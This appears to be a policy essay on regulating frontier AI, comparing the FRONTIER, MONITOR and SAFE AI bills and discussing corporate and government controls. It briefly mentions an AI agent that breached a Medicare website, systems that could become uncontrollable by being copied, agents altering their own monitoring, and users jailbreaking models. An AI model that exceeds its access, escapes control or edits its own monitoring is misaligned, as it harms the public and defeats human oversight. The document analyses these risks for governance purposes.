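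Governments can also compel companies to share information. OpenAI took 83 days to email the Australian government about the Medicare breach, and a law with a deadline would have made that delay an offence. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on transparency, safety plans and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). But Michael Posner, a professor of ethics and finance at New York University, notes that the California and New York laws don't let regulators pause a model's deployment or require a company to reduce its risks.

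Above all, a regulator can act before anyone is hurt. Tallarita, quoted in Jotwell, wants "extraordinary legal controls" like those on nuclear proliferation and biological hazards. Governments license those who hold enriched uranium, and international inspectors check that none has gone missing. Laboratories need permission to keep the most dangerous germs and must follow strict containment rules, and an official can close a careless laboratory before any germ escapes.

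AI would be harder to control in this way than uranium, which is scarce and physical, because a trained model is a file that someone can copy. The chips and data centres that companies use to train the largest models are easier to find, so regulators could watch those. But Goemans and colleagues report that a new technique let a small model from Alibaba's Qwen family match OpenAI's much more powerful o3-mini by using more computing power as it answered. If such methods keep improving, dangerous abilities will not always come from the largest training runs.

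Nuclear controls have also partly failed. Nine countries now have nuclear weapons, and Strine cites the failure to limit them as evidence that nobody can stop AI from advancing. Still, many more countries could have built such weapons and did not. Controls that slow the spread of a danger are very useful when each failure is survivable. They are much less useful if a single failure could kill everyone, though even then they would delay it.

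Strine bases his own case for regulation on the history of companies that made money from tobacco, asbestos, leaded petrol and opioids. He writes that shareholders often earn back more than they invested in companies that never fully pay for the damage their products cause. He compares unregulated competition to a football match with a weak referee, where even the cleanest players foul "just to survive" by the second half. He also wants strict liability for harm caused by AI, at least at first, with the bill passing up the chain of owners until it reaches a company that can pay. If none can, individual investors would have to pay, losing the protection of limited liability.

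Strine's history shows that voluntary restraint has often failed, but also that governments mostly regulated those products after years of harm. He points out that London's famous fog was really pollution and went away after regulation. Britain passed its Clean Air Act in 1956, four years after a smog that killed thousands of Londoners. No government could learn from human extinction and regulate afterward.

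A government could find an uncontrollable system as hard to stop as a board would. It has stronger tools, such as cutting the power to a data centre or ordering other companies to disconnect their computers, but it too would have to find every copy. Tallarita's warning is therefore mainly an argument for acting early. Governments are better suited to this because they can make every company wait, while a board can stop only its own.

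### The bills before Congress in December 2026

By early December, members of the US Congress had put forward three serious bills on frontier AI. The oldest, the FRONTIER Act, first appeared in July with support from both parties. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) described that version as uniform national standards for audits, incident reports and risk assessments, meant to avoid a patchwork of state rules. Representative Lori Trahan has since revised it. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act released a draft on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service, and Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act the next day.

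*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three AI bills. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside companies |
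| Rule for releasing a model | No binding federal safety standards | The government must approve it first | It must meet government safety standards |
| Direct limits on the pace of development | No | No | The government could require them |
| Sponsors | A Democrat | A Democrat | Two Democrats and a Republican |

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. Its evaluators would test models before companies used them internally as well as before release, so the law would cover agents like the one that breached the Medicare website. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against outsiders. The government could also require companies to set limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that the act could in effect ban fully automated AI research. This would give legal force to the kind of slowdown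 that many AI employees and executives called for earlier in the year.

The bill's sponsors argue against voluntary governance much as Tallarita does. "No industry gets to police itself," Congresswoman Sara Jacobs said, adding that under the bill Americans' safety would never depend on "a company's promise". Schiff drew a similar lesson from social media. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) welcomed companies' offers to host independent monitors but argued that only legislation could require every company to have them.

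The SAFE AI Act's main weakness is its timetable. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost as soon as the bill passed, but most of the other measures would start 18 months later, in July 2028 if Congress passed it in January 2027. An emergency order works only if someone recognises the emergency and the company can still stop the model, and the evaluators who might notice a problem would not be in place until then. None of the three bills is law yet. A White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors.

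### Who might escape the rules, and who would write them

Even a strict law on frontier companies would not restrain criminals or terrorists, because someone who wants to build a weapon will not apply for a licence. *Why Corporate Regulation Cannot Safeguard Against AI Existential Risks*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that public debate concentrates on "Terminator scenarios" and neglects the more pressing threat from bad actors.

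The institute is right that company rules can't be enough, but rules on security and access would still hinder most malicious users, who can't train a frontier model and have to use, jailbreak or steal one that a company built. The rules help less when these users can download a model of similar ability and remove its safeguards. Goemans and colleagues therefore want governments to oversee cloud computing and AI agents too, and to prepare society to withstand attacks that get through.

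Regulators may also end up serving the companies they regulate. Strine worries about this in the United States, where the Supreme Court's 2010 *Citizens United* decision let companies spend freely on political campaigns. He would require a supermajority of a company's stockholders to approve such spending. Anthropic gave critics a more specific example in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reported that the company had been circulating a draft bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act of the time. He thought the bill might even add legal obstacles to stopping the release of a dangerous model.

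Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, suspects that talk of extinction is a form of lobbying. Tobacco companies answered evidence of harm by calling for more research, and he argues that AI companies instead flood public debate with potential future risks. A company could do this while lobbying for weak rules and resisting any duty that would cost it money this year. Its motives matter less if the rules are strong. The industry does not yet seem to control the outcome, since all three December bills would let the government block a model and would leave stronger state laws in place. But lobbyists will have many chances to weaken the bills before any becomes law.

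Governments want powerful AI too, so they are not neutral regulators. Strine describes an arms race between democratic and authoritarian countries, and in February 2026 the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to remove guardrails. Goemans and colleagues add that a government could combine a model with classified data or military hardware and create abilities that its developer never tested. A regulator in the Commerce Department might have little power over the US military and none over another country's. Strine therefore wants the richer democracies to cooperate on rules, but that would leave out some of the countries in the race.

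The political theorist and sociologist Isabelle Ferreras doubts that product rules suit AI. A car has a definite use, so engineers can add seat belts and limit the number of passengers. But people keep revising both the means and the ends of AI, so Ferreras concludes that firms themselves must be redesigned. The SAFE AI Act would partly address her concern, because evaluators working inside a company could follow its decisions as they change. But it would leave most of those decisions to the people who make them now.

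The law professor Stavros Gadinis argues that corporate law already regulates AI. Companies themselves make the most important decisions, which concern training, testing and release, and *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* finds that public rules often copy what companies did first. Microsoft, for instance, has a committee of about 40 senior leaders that develops its AI principles, an office that applies them, and a review process that has handled more than 900 sensitive uses. Gadinis sees largely the same structure in the European Union's AI Act.

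This describes well where AI governance happens but does little to show that such governance is enough, and Gadinis does not claim that it is. In his image, corporate law marks "where the fences stand" but does not set a company's direction. He also gives an example of failure. In June 2025, OpenAI's systems flagged an account for planning gun violence, and a safety team urged the company to tell the authorities. Its leaders only closed the account, because the case did not meet their own threshold of a "credible and imminent" threat. The user later carried out the shooting at Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026. Canada has since introduced legislation that may make reporting such threats compulsory. The company had the information, the staff and a procedure, but no outside authority had decided how serious a threat must be before the company has to report it.

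### What boards would still have to do

A statute is incomplete in the same way as the carmaker's contract. Legislators can require tests for the dangers they know about, but a new model may do something that no rule covers. The company will usually decide whether to keep the model running while officials work out whether they have the power to intervene. Residual control rights would still matter under the SAFE AI Act, though they would cover fewer decisions.

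Regulators would also depend on companies for much of their information. Evaluators can read documents and run tests, but employees are more likely to know which results worried people and which tests nobody ran. Strine wants boards to make it safe for employees to raise such concerns, and to have the committee that sets executives' pay also listen to the workforce. He suggests that directors use AI to catch what people miss. A system that compared opioid sales with the number of patients who needed the drugs might have exposed the opioid epidemic earlier. So's experiment is a reason for directors to check an AI system's instructions before relying on it.

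Companies could also make their own rules more specific. Jotwell suggests that if nobody can align managers with a social goal, the remaining option is to write more of the goal into contracts. A charter might bar a company from letting an AI agent change its own monitoring, or require the full board to approve any model that fails a particular test. The problem, according to Gatti, is that the lawyers who draft such terms work for managers or investors, and nobody involved in the drafting represents the public. A regulator could do so by making its approval of the terms a condition of a licence.

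Tallarita himself expects good corporate governance to help "in the transitional phase", before governments take responsibility. Under the SAFE AI Act's timetable, that phase would last at least another year and a half, and companies would probably train several generations of models in that time.
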